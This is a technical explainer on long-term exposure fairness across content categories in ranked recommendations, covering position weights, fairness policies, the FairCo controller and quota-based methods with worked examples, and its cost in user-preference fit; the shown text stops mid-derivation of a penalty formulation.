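# Long-term exposure fairness across content categories in ranked recommendations, and its cost in user-preference fit

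## What is exposure in a ranked list, and why do some categories get so little of it?

Research on exposure fairness studies how ranked lists divide users' attention among items, and so among the people and organisations behind them. These lists come from recommender systems, which are software that selects items such as songs, news articles, job adverts or videos for a user from a stock too large to browse. Most recommenders put first whatever the user will probably like best, but a platform, editor or regulator may also want local news, minority viewpoints or domestic films to reach a minimum audience. Long-term exposure fairness applies that requirement to all the lists in a period, such as a day or a month, so any single list may fall short of it. Meeting the requirement means that some users get lists that depart from their predicted tastes.

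A recommender system predicts how relevant each item is to the user, sorts the items by that prediction, and shows the top of the list, usually between one and twenty items (Rampisela, 2025, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*). "Relevance" here means how well an item suits the user, as far as a model can tell from past clicks, ratings or purchases. For example, the social network X published the code of its For You feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026, *X's algorithm source code drops*), and it describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. An earlier release multiplied the probability of each kind of engagement by a weight, added the results, and ranked posts by the total, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10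 for a reply, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. This score doesn't account for how much attention the post's topic has already had. A list sorted purely this way is the preference-only ranking, the usual baseline for measuring how much a fairness policy reduces the fit with user preferences.

### Position weights

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, which researchers call position bias. Researchers quantify it by giving each rank a position weight, the assumed probability that a user looks there. An item's exposure in one list is the weight of its rank. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, likewise define exposure as the probability that the user examines the item. The two most common formulas for position weights are logarithmic and reciprocal. Some researchers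 prefer a geometric rule, in which a fixed fraction of users continues from each rank to the next.

| Rank r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 1/log₂(r + 1) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Reciprocal, 1/r | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Geometric, 0.8^(r − 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On a five-item list the top item takes 34% of all exposure under logarithmic weights and 44% under reciprocal ones.

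These formulas are conventions, and real attention can differ considerably from them. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed where 87 people looked while choosing films on a page laid out like a streaming service, with ten horizontal rows. Participants looked at the top-left film on 91% of 2,375 screens and at the first film of the sixth row on 57%. That is a fall of a little over a third, whereas the logarithmic formula gives a fall of 64% between ranks 1 and 6 and the reciprocal formula gives 83%. Along the top row, attention dropped to 79% at the second film but was back up to 84% at the fifth. The effect of position on later actions, such as marking a favourite, is even harder to interpret. On a platform for one-off jobs, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users were about 10 percentage points less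 likely to mark a recommendation as a favourite at position 16 than at position 1, but the order was not randomised, so some of the drop may reflect weaker recommendations lower down.

A platform can improve on a textbook formula by measuring its own position weights. Muskaan, Dhaliwal and Seth (2019) did this in *Fairness and Diversity in the Recommendation and Ranking of Participatory Media Content*, using call logs from Mobile Vaani, a service in rural central India on which callers listen to a ranked list of audio messages over the phone. From the logs, they calculated the probability of a caller reaching each rank. The size of every exposure gap depends on the choice of weights. If users looked at all positions equally, order would not affect exposure.

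### How a two-point lead becomes a whole page

Morik and colleagues use a news site to illustrate how sorting by relevance affects categories. The site shows every reader the same front page of twenty articles, ten from right-leaning sources and ten from left-leaning ones. The site's operators know exactly what readers want, which is only the right-leaning articles for 51% of them and only the left-leaning ones for the other 49%. Each right-leaning article therefore has an average relevance of 0.51 and each left-leaning article 0.49, so sorting by relevance puts the right-leaning articles in ranks 1 to 10 and the left-leaning ones in ranks 11 to 20.

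Under logarithmic weights, the top ten positions get 64.5% of the page's exposure and the bottom ten get 35.5%. Under reciprocal weights the split is 81 to 19, and if the page has room for only ten articles, it is 100 to 0. A two-point difference in demand therefore becomes a difference in exposure of 29, 63 or 100 points, because sorting preserves the order of the items but not the size of the gaps between them. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) make the same point about ties in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*. Two equally relevant items still need an order, so a single fixed list always gives one of them more exposure than the other. They can get equal exposure only across several lists in which their order changes.

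The imbalance in this example depends on everyone getting the same page. If the site instead personalised perfectly and showed each reader their preferred side first, right-leaning articles would get 50.3% of exposure under logarithmic weights, so the two groups would be nearly equal. Each reader would still have to scroll past ten articles from their preferred side to reach one from the other. The 51/49 problem also reappears within one person's list when that person's tastes are mixed. For example, a reader who slightly prefers football to theatre gets football in every top slot. Personalisation also does little for a category that few users put first.

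So far we have assumed perfect knowledge of what readers want. Real recommenders have to infer it from behaviour, which can add another source of imbalance. Morik and colleagues describe a front page that starts the day in random order and is then sorted by number of reads. If the first reader opens the article in position 3, that article moves to the top for the second reader, where more people find it and read it. The count therefore reflects position as well as interest. In their simulation, the error in relevance estimated from raw counts levelled off at about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many users arrived. Dividing each click by the probability that the user had looked at that position brought the error close to zero. Better estimates prevent a chance early read from giving an article a permanent lead, but they don't change the 51/49 split, which arises even with perfect knowledge.

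### Identical posts on Bluesky

If exposure depended only on demand for the content, two posts with the same words would get roughly the same exposure. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, tested this on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a custom feed, an independently run recommendation algorithm that other users can subscribe to. From February to April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 public feeds about every ten minutes, and had 297,093 complete snapshots after filtering. Within these, they looked for byte-identical posts by different authors that were published within two hours of each other and were at most a week old when the feed produced its list. They found 64,853 matched sets across 250 feeds.

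In 33% of the sets, one copy made the list and another did not. In 6.8%, one copy reached the top ten while another was absent. Among sets of exactly two posts with at least one on the list, the average gap in logarithmic weight was 0.102. In the most unequal tenth of these sets, the gap reached 0.25, the full weight of a post at rank 15. Tightening the two-hour window to 30 minutes only reduced the average gap to 0.085, so timing explains little of it.

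The gap was associated with the author's record on that particular feed. Newcomers, meaning authors whose posts the feed had never returned before, got 0.061 less reciprocal-rank weight for the same text, which is roughly the full weight of rank 16. When a newcomer's copy competed with one from an author the feed had already featured, the newcomer's ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even in the 746 match-ups where the newcomer had more followers, the newcomer's copy ranked lower 74% of the time. None of the 304 media and post-type features that Wang and Singhal tested, such as an attached image, showed a detectable association with the gap.

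This is good evidence that posts with the same text can get different exposure, but weaker evidence about why. Wang and Singhal acknowledge that most of the feeds are black boxes, and a feed that admits only hand-picked accounts would produce the same pattern without any bias in its ranking. The duplicates are mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, and "new" means new within a three-month window. The study also compares authors, while exposure policies usually concern categories. Still, a category whose authors are mostly newcomers would start at a disadvantage on feeds like these, whatever readers thought of its content.

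### Exposure over a horizon, and three policies

A category is any group of items that has an exposure target: a topic, a viewpoint, a genre, a type of source. Its total exposure over a planning horizon of T lists is the sum of the position weights of all its items in all those lists:

E(c) = Σ over lists t = 1…T of Σ over items i in c of v(rank of i in list t)

where v is the position weight, and an item that is not on the list contributes zero. Dividing by the total for all categories gives the category's share, s(c). If each item belongs to one category and the lists all have the same length, the total never changes. A thousand five-item lists contain about 2,950 units of exposure under logarithmic weights, and whatever one category gains, others lose.

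Definitions of exposure vary, and the choice affects the measured values. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia, 2025) counts each appearance as one unit regardless of position, which suits a small set of items that users take in together. Morik and colleagues use a group's average exposure per item. When categories differ in size, equalizing this average is different from equalizing total exposure. If one category has two items and another has twenty, equal totals give items in the small category ten times as much exposure, on average, as items in the large one.

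With m categories, the three policies that recur in this field are:

- Minimum exposure: s(c) ≥ f for every category c, where f is the guaranteed floor.
- Equal exposure: s(c) = 1/m for every category c.
- Relevance-proportional exposure: s(c) = R(c) / (R(1) + … + R(m)), where R(c) is the summed average relevance of the items in category c.

Floors can also differ by category, as long as they sum to no more than 1. Rio and colleagues write the targets as a list of shares that sum to 1 and allow each category to fall short by a small tolerance. They note that the shares could come from a law, such as one requiring a certain share of domestic products, or from a contract with a producer who has paid for placement. For a service with no natural end date, they restart the count after every T users.

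Equal exposure is the special case of minimum exposure in which the guaranteed share is as high as possible. Shares sum to 1, so if each of m categories gets at least f, then f cannot exceed 1/m, and at f = 1/m every category gets exactly that share. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) describes the counterpart for single items, the "maximin share", which is the number of available slots divided by the number of items, rounded down. Muskaan and colleagues tried both minimum and equal exposure on a Mobile Vaani topic with five categories, over 100 hours of programming, or about a month at three hours a day. Their minimum of 5% per category reserved a quarter of all exposure and left the rest to follow user preference, while equal exposure, at 20% per category, reserved all of it.

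On the 51/49 front page, the preference-only ranking already satisfies a 5% floor under either weighting. Equal exposure requires a 50/50 split, which the site can reach by putting the left-leaning block on top for every second reader. Proportional exposure requires 51/49, which under logarithmic weights means putting the right-leaning block on top for about 53% of readers. The two policies are this similar only because demand is nearly even. If demand were 90/10, proportional exposure would require a 90/10 split, while equal exposure would still require 50/50.

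### Measures of evenness and of cost

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly exposure is divided. It is calculated by ordering the m shares from smallest to largest, multiplying the j-th share by (2j − m − 1), adding the results, and dividing by m. Four equal shares give 0, and shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% give 0.25. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) gives the maximum as 1, where a single item receives all the exposure. This is approximately right for thousands of items, but for m categories the formula's maximum is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.75 for four categories and 0.5 for two. The preference-only front page, with its 64.5/35.5 split, has a Gini coefficient of 0.15, which is more uneven than it may sound because the maximum for two categories is 0.5.

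The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by squaring each share and adding the squares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market where four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for an index of 2,600 out of a maximum of 10,000, or 0.26 out of 1 when the shares are written as fractions. Muskaan and colleagues apply the index to the contents of one list, where ten items split six to four between two categories give 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

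Preference-fit loss is measured separately from exposure, and one way to express it is as a fall in normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) multiplies each item's relevance by its logarithmic position weight and adds up the results. A three-item list whose first and third items are relevant has a DCG of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Putting both relevant items on top would give the highest possible DCG, 1.63. NDCG is the actual DCG divided by the highest possible DCG, which here is 0.92.

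Muskaan and colleagues use another measure, the normalised root-mean-square deviation. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each item's exposure under the policy and under the preference-only ranking, divided by a typical exposure such as the mean. If two categories' shares of exposure go from 60/40 to 50/50, each moves by 10 points, and dividing by the mean share of 50 gives 0.2.

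These two measures can give very different results for the same policy. In the front-page example, alternating the blocks gives each side half the exposure. Under the preference-only ranking, a right-leaning reader's list has a DCG of 4.54 and a left-leaning reader's has 2.50, for an average of 3.54 across the readership. With alternation, both kinds of reader average 3.52, so average DCG falls by 0.6%. The normalised deviation, computed on category shares, is 0.29, because each group's share has moved 14.5 points from a mean of 50. DCG measures how much relevance users lost, which is very little when demand is almost evenly split, while the deviation measures how far exposure moved, whether or not anybody minded. The average also hides a difference between the groups, since left-leaning readers gain about one unit of DCG and right-leaning readers lose about one.

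### Diversity in one list, fairness over many

Some of the literature uses "diversity" and "fairness" interchangeably, but Muskaan and colleagues separate them by time scale. Diversity means that a single list contains several categories, while fairness concerns how exposure is divided across all the lists over the horizon. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, draw a similar line between fairness in a single output and fairness across multiple outputs. The measures differ accordingly. *Repeat-bias-aware Optimization of Beyond-accuracy Metrics for Next Basket Recommendation* (2025), a study of grocery-style recommendations, scores diversity as the number of categories in a basket divided by the basket's size, and fairness as the gap in average exposure between popular and unpopular items.

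Even exposure over time and diversity within each list can occur separately. Suppose that five categories share ten-item lists. A platform could fill each list from a single category and rotate through the five. Over the horizon, every category would get 20% of exposure and the Gini coefficient would be 0, but each list would have the maximum HHI of 1, and a user who visited once would see only one category. Muskaan and colleagues added a diversity rule to their system to rule out such solutions. Now suppose that every list contains two items from each category, always in the same order. Each list has an HHI of 0.2, the lowest possible with five categories. But under logarithmic weights, the category in ranks 1 and 2 gets 36% of exposure, while the one in ranks 9 and 10 gets 13%. A rule that uses only the current list as input can control the HHI. To even out exposure over time by moving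 the last category to the top in some lists, the platform has to keep a record of the exposure each category got in earlier lists.

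## How can a record of past exposure steer the next list?

Before each new list, a platform can compare each category's past exposure with its target exposure and move the categories that are behind towards the top. Muskaan and colleagues do this by sorting items by the exposure they still lack. Morik and colleagues keep relevance in the score and add a boost that grows with the deficit. Categories can reach their targets under either method, but users may see quite different lists in the meantime.

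### Why the target covers many lists

No single list can give equally relevant items equal exposure, so *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) defines fairness over a series of lists. Every item should have the same ratio of accumulated attention to accumulated relevance, so an item that ranks too low today can recover the shortfall later. The paper calls this equity of amortised attention ("amortised" means spread over the series). Equal exposure is the special case in which every item counts as equally relevant. Biega and colleagues suggest it where the operator suspects a bias in the relevance scores and can't correct it, or for a list of candidates on an election information site.

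Biega and colleagues measure unfairness by scaling attention and relevance so that each sums to one in every list, then adding up the gaps between each item's total attention and total relevance. Suppose that 100 items are equally relevant and users look only at the top place. With a fixed order, the top item gets 0.99 too much attention in each list and the other 99 get 0.01 too little, so unfairness grows by 1.98 per list without limit. If the items take turns on top, unfairness rises to 50 after 50 lists and returns to zero after 100. Biega and colleagues found the same cycle in simulations on Airbnb listings. When all attention went to the top place, unfairness came back close to zero about once every 1,728 lists for Geneva and every 4,529 for Hong Kong, the number of listings in each city. An item-level target therefore needs a long horizon, whereas five categories can each have a turn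 on top within five lists.

A recommender can meet its exposure target for each category while a few items in that category get most of the exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (Mansoury and Mobasher, 2023) illustrates this with five rounds of four-item lists and two groups of items. Each group gets half the places in every round, in roughly equal positions. But an algorithm that ignores past exposure keeps choosing the same items from each group, and after five rounds four items have most of the exposure. A second algorithm splits every round between the groups in the same way but picks items that have had less exposure so far, and the items end up with nearly equal exposure.

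Mansoury and Mobasher then simulated 600 rounds of film recommendations on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and fed the simulated clicks back into the users' profiles. One version gave every film the same exposure target in each round. The other lowered the target for films that had already had a lot of exposure. Over the 600 rounds, the second version showed more of the catalogue and divided exposure more evenly, and both versions ranked films only slightly less accurately than the plain recommender. The simulation set targets for single films, so it is stronger evidence for keeping a record of exposure in general than for keeping one for groups. The published formula is also odd because it divides a film's target for the round by its accumulated exposure and rounds down, which gives zero whenever the exposure exceeds the target. The size of the improvement may therefore depend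 on how the code handles films with a target of zero.

### From a month's total to a quota for each item

Muskaan and colleagues record exposure item by item, so they can control both levels. They first estimate the total exposure available over the whole period by multiplying the expected number of callers by the probability that a caller reaches each rank. This forecast is reasonable on Mobile Vaani because traffic is steady and the operator caps hourly usage for budget reasons. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 hourly lists of ten items, with 20 callers per list and logarithmic weights that sum to 4.54 across the ten ranks. The total is then 100 × 20 × 4.54, or about 9,090 units.

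The next step is to divide this total among the categories. A classifier predicts which items a group of callers with similar tastes will like, and only those items become candidates. If 30 of 100 candidates belong to a category, its preference share is 30%. A minimum-exposure policy raises any share below the floor, at the expense of the others. An equal-exposure policy gives each of five categories 20%, or about 1,820 units, regardless of preference share.

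The system then divides each category's amount among its candidates, either equally or in proportion to moderators' ratings. With equal division, each candidate gets a quota of about 450 units in a category of four, and about 45 in a category of 40. Muskaan and colleagues considered filling out a category that has few candidates with duplicates or with items the classifier had rejected, but in the version they built, the few approved items get larger quotas instead.

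From here the method is a loop. In plain pseudocode:

```
LONG-TERM FAIRNESS
for each item i:
    received[i] = 0
    remaining[i] = quota[i]
for each time slot:
    list = SHORT-TERM DIVERSITY(items, remaining)
    play list to everyone who calls during the slot
    for each item i:
        add the number of times callers heard i to received[i]
        remaining[i] = quota[i] - received[i]
```

The quota is a forecast, but the running count uses what callers actually heard, so an item they skipped past moves up in later lists. If traffic is much higher or lower than expected, the operator has to recompute the quotas.

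Remaining exposure differs from an exposure deficit, which compares what an item has received with what it should have received by now. Sorting by either gives the same order when all quotas are equal, but when quotas differ, sorting by remaining exposure favors items with large quotas first. For example, if two items share 100 one-item lists with quotas of 70 and 30, the first item fills the first 40 lists, until both have 30 left, and then they alternate. Both meet their quotas by list 100, but the second item has no exposure in the first 40 lists. Sorting by the deficit to date would have shown it in about three of every ten lists from the start.

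New items raise a similar problem. An item that arrives late with a full quota goes straight to the top, because it has received no exposure yet. In Biega and colleagues' system, a new item starts with a balance of zero, which places it between the items that have had too much exposure and those that have had too little.

### Caps on each category within a list

If the most underexposed items all belong to one category, sorting by remaining exposure fills the whole list with that category. Muskaan and colleagues prevent this with a method for single lists from *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017). For every rank p, the operator caps the number of items from each category in the top p places. Muskaan and colleagues set this cap at p times the category's target share.

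```
SHORT-TERM DIVERSITY(items, remaining)
sort items by remaining exposure, largest first
for each rank p from 1 to the length of the list:
    go down the sorted items and find the first one that
        is not yet on the list, and
        would not take its category over the cap for the top p places
    if there is one, put it at rank p
    otherwise, put the first unused item at rank p
return the list
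```

Celis and colleagues prove that filling the list from the top in this way produces the most valuable list that respects the caps. They assume that each item belongs to only one category and that a more valuable item gains at least as much from a higher place as a less valuable one does. The second assumption holds whenever a placement's value is the item's value times the position weight, as in DCG. They take a supposedly better list, find the first rank where it differs from the greedy one, and show that moving the greedy choice to that rank never breaks a cap or lowers the total value.

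The first assumption is more restrictive in practice, because an article can have a topic, a viewpoint and a type of source at once. When items can belong to three or more categories, even deciding whether any list satisfies the caps is NP-hard, so every known exact method can become impractically slow on large problems.

In the Mobile Vaani system, "value" means remaining exposure. The proof therefore guarantees that the items furthest from their quotas get the best places the caps allow, but it does not establish how much users will like the list. Once an item has passed the classifier, a caller's degree of interest in it does not affect its position.

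Muskaan and colleagues don't say how to round the caps, though the choice greatly affects the list. With five categories at 20% each and a list of ten, the cap at rank 1 is 0.2 items. Rounding up allows one item per category in the top five and two in the top ten, so every list contains two items from each category, and the record of past exposure affects only which items appear and in what order. If only whole items within the literal cap may enter, no item qualifies for ranks 1 to 4. The last rule in the pseudocode then applies and places the items with the most remaining exposure, which could all come from one category. Celis and colleagues would instead report that the caps are infeasible. A live phone service can't do that, since callers need something to listen to, but it should at least log how often it uses the fallback rule.

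### FairCo adds the deficit to relevance

Morik and colleagues call their method FairCo, short for fairness controller. It is a proportional controller, which means that it applies a correction in proportion to the current error, as a simple thermostat might heat a room harder the colder it is. Each item's score in list t is

score(i) = R(i) + λ · err(c)

where R(i) is the item's predicted relevance to the current user on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the item's category, and λ (lambda) is a positive number called the gain. The error term is

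err(c) = (t − 1) · [max over categories g of X(g)/M(g) − X(c)/M(c)]

Here X(c) is the average exposure per list the category has had so far, and M(c) is its merit, the exposure it deserves relative to the other categories. The bracket compares the category with the one that has had the most exposure for its merit, which gets no boost. Multiplying by t − 1 turns the average per list into a running total, so a category that stays behind gets a larger boost with every list.

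In the original version, X is exposure per item and M is the average relevance of the category's items, which makes exposure proportional to relevance. To give categories fixed shares instead, an operator can set X to the category's total exposure and M to its target share. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) uses a controller of this general kind, which corrects towards an explicit exposure target.

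The gain, λ, determines how much relevance the controller trades away for a given deficit. With λ = 0.01, a category needs an accumulated deficit of 30 units to overtake another whose items are 0.3 more relevant. With λ = 1, it needs 0.3 units, which a single list can produce. A small gain closes gaps slowly and smoothly, while a large one can make categories swing between the top and the bottom from one list to the next. Morik and colleagues tried several gains and found that 0.01 worked well across their experiments, but it isn't a universal default because its effect depends on the scale of the relevance scores and the number of lists in the horizon.

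They prove that, for any positive gain λ, the average disparity between categories shrinks to zero at a rate of O(1/τ), where τ is the number of lists. This means the disparity is never more than some constant divided by τ, so ten times as many lists reduce that limit to a tenth. Relevance scores differ by at most 1. Once the accumulated gap between two categories exceeds 1/λ, their boosts differ by more than 1, and every item in the underexposed category ranks above every item in the other. The gap then can't grow. The list that pushes the gap past 1/λ can add at most Δ, the largest difference in exposure per unit of merit that one list can create. Unless the accumulated gap was already larger when the controller started, it therefore never exceeds 1/λ + Δ, and dividing by τ gives the limit on the average. With λ = 0.01, the limit after 3,000 lists is a little over 100/3,000, or 0.033.

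The theorem requires that categories be disjoint, that targets be fixed, and that any category ranked entirely above another get at least as much exposure per unit of merit in that list. The third condition rules out targets so low that a category exceeds them even when ranked last. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) uses the name "expohedron" for the set of average exposures that some mixture of orderings can produce, and no controller can reach a target outside this set.

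The theorem covers exposure but not relevance. In a comparison with another online method, *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (2022) found that FairCo reduced unfairness to very low values, but that it has no clear objective function and no guarantee about user utility. Because every positive gain eventually leads to the full target, an operator can't use the gain to choose a permanent compromise, such as accepting half the unfairness in return for only a quarter of the loss in user utility.

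### FairCo on simulated news readers

Morik and colleagues tested FairCo on samples of 30 real news articles, using left-right scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates the political bias of news sources. Each simulated reader had a political position and a breadth of interest, which together determined the chance of wanting to read a given article. All readers saw the current version of a single shared list. The researchers compared FairCo with sorting by raw reads and with sorting by a relevance estimate that corrects for an article's place in the list.

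Sorting by raw reads produced the lowest NDCG, and its unfairness stayed high no matter how many readers arrived. Sorting by corrected relevance produced the highest NDCG but only marginally less unfairness. FairCo reduced unfairness substantially, with an NDCG slightly below the best. This held when anywhere from one to 15 of the 30 articles leaned left, and when one political side dominated the readership. It also held when the first readers of the day all leaned right, which gave right-leaning articles a head start that sorting by raw reads never corrected.

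The simulation's conditions were favourable for a controller. The simulated readers looked at each position with exactly the probability that FairCo assumed, whereas real position weights are uncertain, and they didn't leave if they disliked the page. The results still show that the method can work while relevance estimates are changing, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The news experiments also used a version of FairCo that equalises clicks, rather than exposure, per unit of merit. Morik and colleagues tested the exposure version on personalised lists of 100 films from five Hollywood studios, and again found much lower unfairness for a small fall in NDCG. But when they measured each version by the other's standard, the two goals differed substantially, and equalising clicks could even make exposure less equal. An operator therefore has to decide what the record should count before tuning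 anything else. *Beyond Exposure* (2026), for example, replaces exposure in the running total with the income that providers earn from it. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies matching services, argues that equal exposure is at best a rough proxy for keeping people on the platform.

### Six lists, worked through

The two methods are easiest to compare on a small example. Categories A, B and C have one item each, with relevance 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for every user, and the position weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Ranking in preference order gives a position-weighted relevance of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3 per list, or 7.8 over six lists. A, B and C get 54.5%, 27.3% and 18.2% of exposure.

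Under equal exposure, each category averages 11/18 of a unit per list, and relevance falls 15%, to 1.1 per list. A platform can achieve this exactly by showing A B C, B C A and C A B twice each. An exposure floor of 18% doesn't reduce relevance, because C already gets slightly more than that in last place. A floor of 25% reduces relevance by 4.8%.

The table shows the results when the platform aims for equal exposure and chooses one list at a time. The deficit-only method breaks ties by relevance. The category caps make no difference, since each category has only one item. FairCo uses a gain of 0.5 and equal merits.

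| List | Deficit only: order | Exposure so far (A, B, C) | FairCo: order | Exposure so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C | 1.00, 0.50, 0.33 | A B C | 1.00, 0.50, 0.33 |
| 2 | C B A | 1.33, 1.00, 1.33 | A B C | 2.00, 1.00, 0.67 |
| 3 | B A C | 1.83, 2.00, 1.67 | B C A | 2.33, 2.00, 1.17 |
| 4 | C A B | 2.33, 2.33, 2.67 | A C B | 3.33, 2.33, 1.67 |
| 5 | A B C | 3.33, 2.83, 3.00 | C B A | 3.67, 2.83, 2.67 |
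| 6 | B C A | 3.67, 3.83, 3.50 | B A C | 4.17, 3.83, 3.00 |

In list 3, for example, FairCo gives A a score of 0.9 with no boost. B is 1 unit behind A, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. C is 1.33 units behind and scores 0.3 + 0.67 = 0.97, which puts it second.

After six lists, sorting by deficit has brought every category within 0.17 units of the equal amount, 3.67, and delivered 6.65 units of relevance, a loss of 14.7%. FairCo has delivered 6.95, a loss of 10.9%, but A still has 38% of exposure and C only 27%. FairCo loses less relevance here only because it hasn't yet equalized exposure. With this gain, the accumulated gap between two categories can't exceed about 2.7 units. After 600 lists, each category will have had around 367 units, so the gap will be negligible, and the loss will be 15%. With a gain of 0.01, all six lists would be in preference order, and B wouldn't overtake A for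 about 60 lists.

Exposure can't be proportional to relevance in this example. The categories would have to get 50%, 33.3% and 16.7% of the exposure, but C gets 18.2% even if it is always ranked last. This violates the theorem's condition, so FairCo would keep C at the bottom and the disparity would never reach zero.

When Muskaan and colleagues implement a floor, they calculate preference shares from the number of approved items, not from the exposure those items would get in a preference-only ranking. In the example, if the classifier approves all three items, each category has a third of the candidates and gets a third of the exposure, with or without a floor. Preference fit then falls by 15% under an 18% floor that should not reduce it. To avoid this, a platform could boost a category only when its accumulated exposure is below the floor, and otherwise leave the preference order alone.

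### When does it help to keep relevance in the score?

FairCo becomes deficit-only sorting as the gain grows, because the boosts outweigh the relevance scores. In the six-list example, the choice between the two seems to hardly matter in the long run because every user there has the same tastes. Total relevance then depends only on how much exposure each category ends up with, regardless of order.

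Users' tastes usually differ, and a controller can use these differences to lose less relevance. Suppose two items compete for two positions with weights 1 and 1/2. Half the users strongly prefer A (0.9 against 0.1), and the other half slightly prefer it (0.5 against 0.45). They arrive in random order. Equal exposure requires B to be on top half the time. Putting B first lowers relevance by 0.4 units for a user with the strong preference and by 0.025 for one with the slight preference. Deficit-only sorting ignores the current user's preferences, so it promotes B equally often to both groups and loses about 13% of relevance. A controller with a small gain puts B on top almost only for users with the slight preference, and loses about 1.5%. If the gain is too large, the boost overrides strong preferences too, and the advantage disappears.

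Recent experiments give similar results, though the evidence is less clear than the headline numbers make it seem. *FARE* (Chinta, Vinh Tran and Katukuri, 2026) simulated 100,000 lists in which each of five categories of financial content was supposed to get the top place 20% of the time. Without any correction, the most popular category got it 28% of the time and the least popular 11.5%. Always putting the most underexposed category first removed the exposure error completely, with an estimated relevance loss of 11.7%. Sending categories that were over their quota to the end of the list removed 70% of the error, with a 9.9% loss. A proportional controller similar to FairCo removed 90%, with a 2.6% loss. Raising its gain from 0.5 to 2 reduced the total error from 0.125 to 0.024 and increased the loss from 1.4% to 2.6%.

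Chinta and colleagues ranked categories by random draws around each predicted click rate, and counted those same draws as relevance when they calculated the loss. In their simulation, the draws vary far more than users' tastes do. A controller can promote a category when its draw happens to be high, so the measured loss looks small even though the user may not benefit. By average click rates alone, any method that divides the top place equally among these five categories loses about 7% of relevance there. Their controller also scales each boost by the model's uncertainty and the time left in the period, and they didn't compare it directly with FairCo. The experiment therefore can't isolate the benefit of adding the exposure deficit to relevance.

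A bonus for diversity can work against a bonus for correcting exposure when both are in the same score. Chinta and colleagues added a second bonus for lists that mix several types of content. A small bonus did no harm, but the highest setting raised the total exposure error from 0.024 to 0.632, well above the 0.247 of the uncorrected ranking. The caps of Celis and colleagues avoid this conflict by keeping diversity out of the score, although tight caps leave less room to correct a deficit.

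A platform can also protect users by limiting how far any one list may fall below its best possible NDCG, but this limit can make a fairness target for the whole period unreachable. Biega and colleagues tested such limits with 100 simulated items and all attention on the top place. When the items were equally relevant, even the strictest limit did not hinder fairness, because swapping them did not lower NDCG. When relevance fell exponentially from one item to the next, requiring each list to keep at least 50% of its best possible NDCG left no room to change the top item, so unfairness grew as fast as it did with no correction.

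All these methods use the exposure each category has already received, but have no information about who will arrive next. They may therefore promote local news to a reader who dislikes it, when a reader who would have chosen it anyway arrives a few minutes later. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026), whose method also carries exposure totals from one request to the next, acknowledges that correcting lists one at a time doesn't guarantee the best result over the whole period.

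## How can planning over the whole period lower the cost?

The relevance lost by showing a category can change from day to day, so correcting one list at a time can lose more relevance than planning over the whole period. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of a news platform with more sports readers at weekends and more political readers during elections. If the platform has to give sports articles some exposure, Saturday is a better day to do it than Tuesday.

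Suppose a platform has one slot and two days of equal traffic. Category A has a relevance of 0.9 on both days. Category B has a relevance of 0.2 on the first day and 0.8 on the second, and it must get half of the total exposure. Always showing A would give an average relevance of 0.9. If the platform splits each day evenly between A and B, the two-day average falls to 0.70, a loss of 22%. If it shows only A on the first day and only B on the second, the average is 0.85, a loss of under 6%. B gets the same exposure either way, but replacing A with B lowers a list's relevance by 0.7 on the first day and only 0.1 on the second.

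To make this saving, the platform has to hold B back on the first day, before it knows what will happen on the second.

### From a target to a price

Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, treat the general version of this problem. An operator, a regulator or a user sets a target for a whole period. For example, a music service might promise local artists half of its exposure over a month, or a shopper might ask for 30% of next month's purchases to come from local sellers. The recommender must rank items for each visitor as they arrive, without seeing later visitors. Its goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

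Σ u(t) − φ · max(0, τ − Σ c(t))

Both sums run over all T lists in the period. u(t) is the position-weighted relevance of list t, c(t) is the category's exposure in that list, and τ (tau) is the category's target for the period. The penalty φ (phi) is how much relevance the operator is willing to give up to avoid one unit of shortfall. With several categories, each has its own target and penalty, so a surplus in one can't cancel a shortfall in another.

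The shortfall depends on all the lists together, so the recommender can't evaluate it one list at a time. But φ · max(0, z) equals the largest value that λz can take when λ is between 0 and φ: if z is positive, the largest value comes from λ = φ, and if z is negative, from λ = 0. Substituting this into the goal gives

min over 0 ≤ λ ≤ φ of { Σ [u(t) + λ · c(t)] − λτ }

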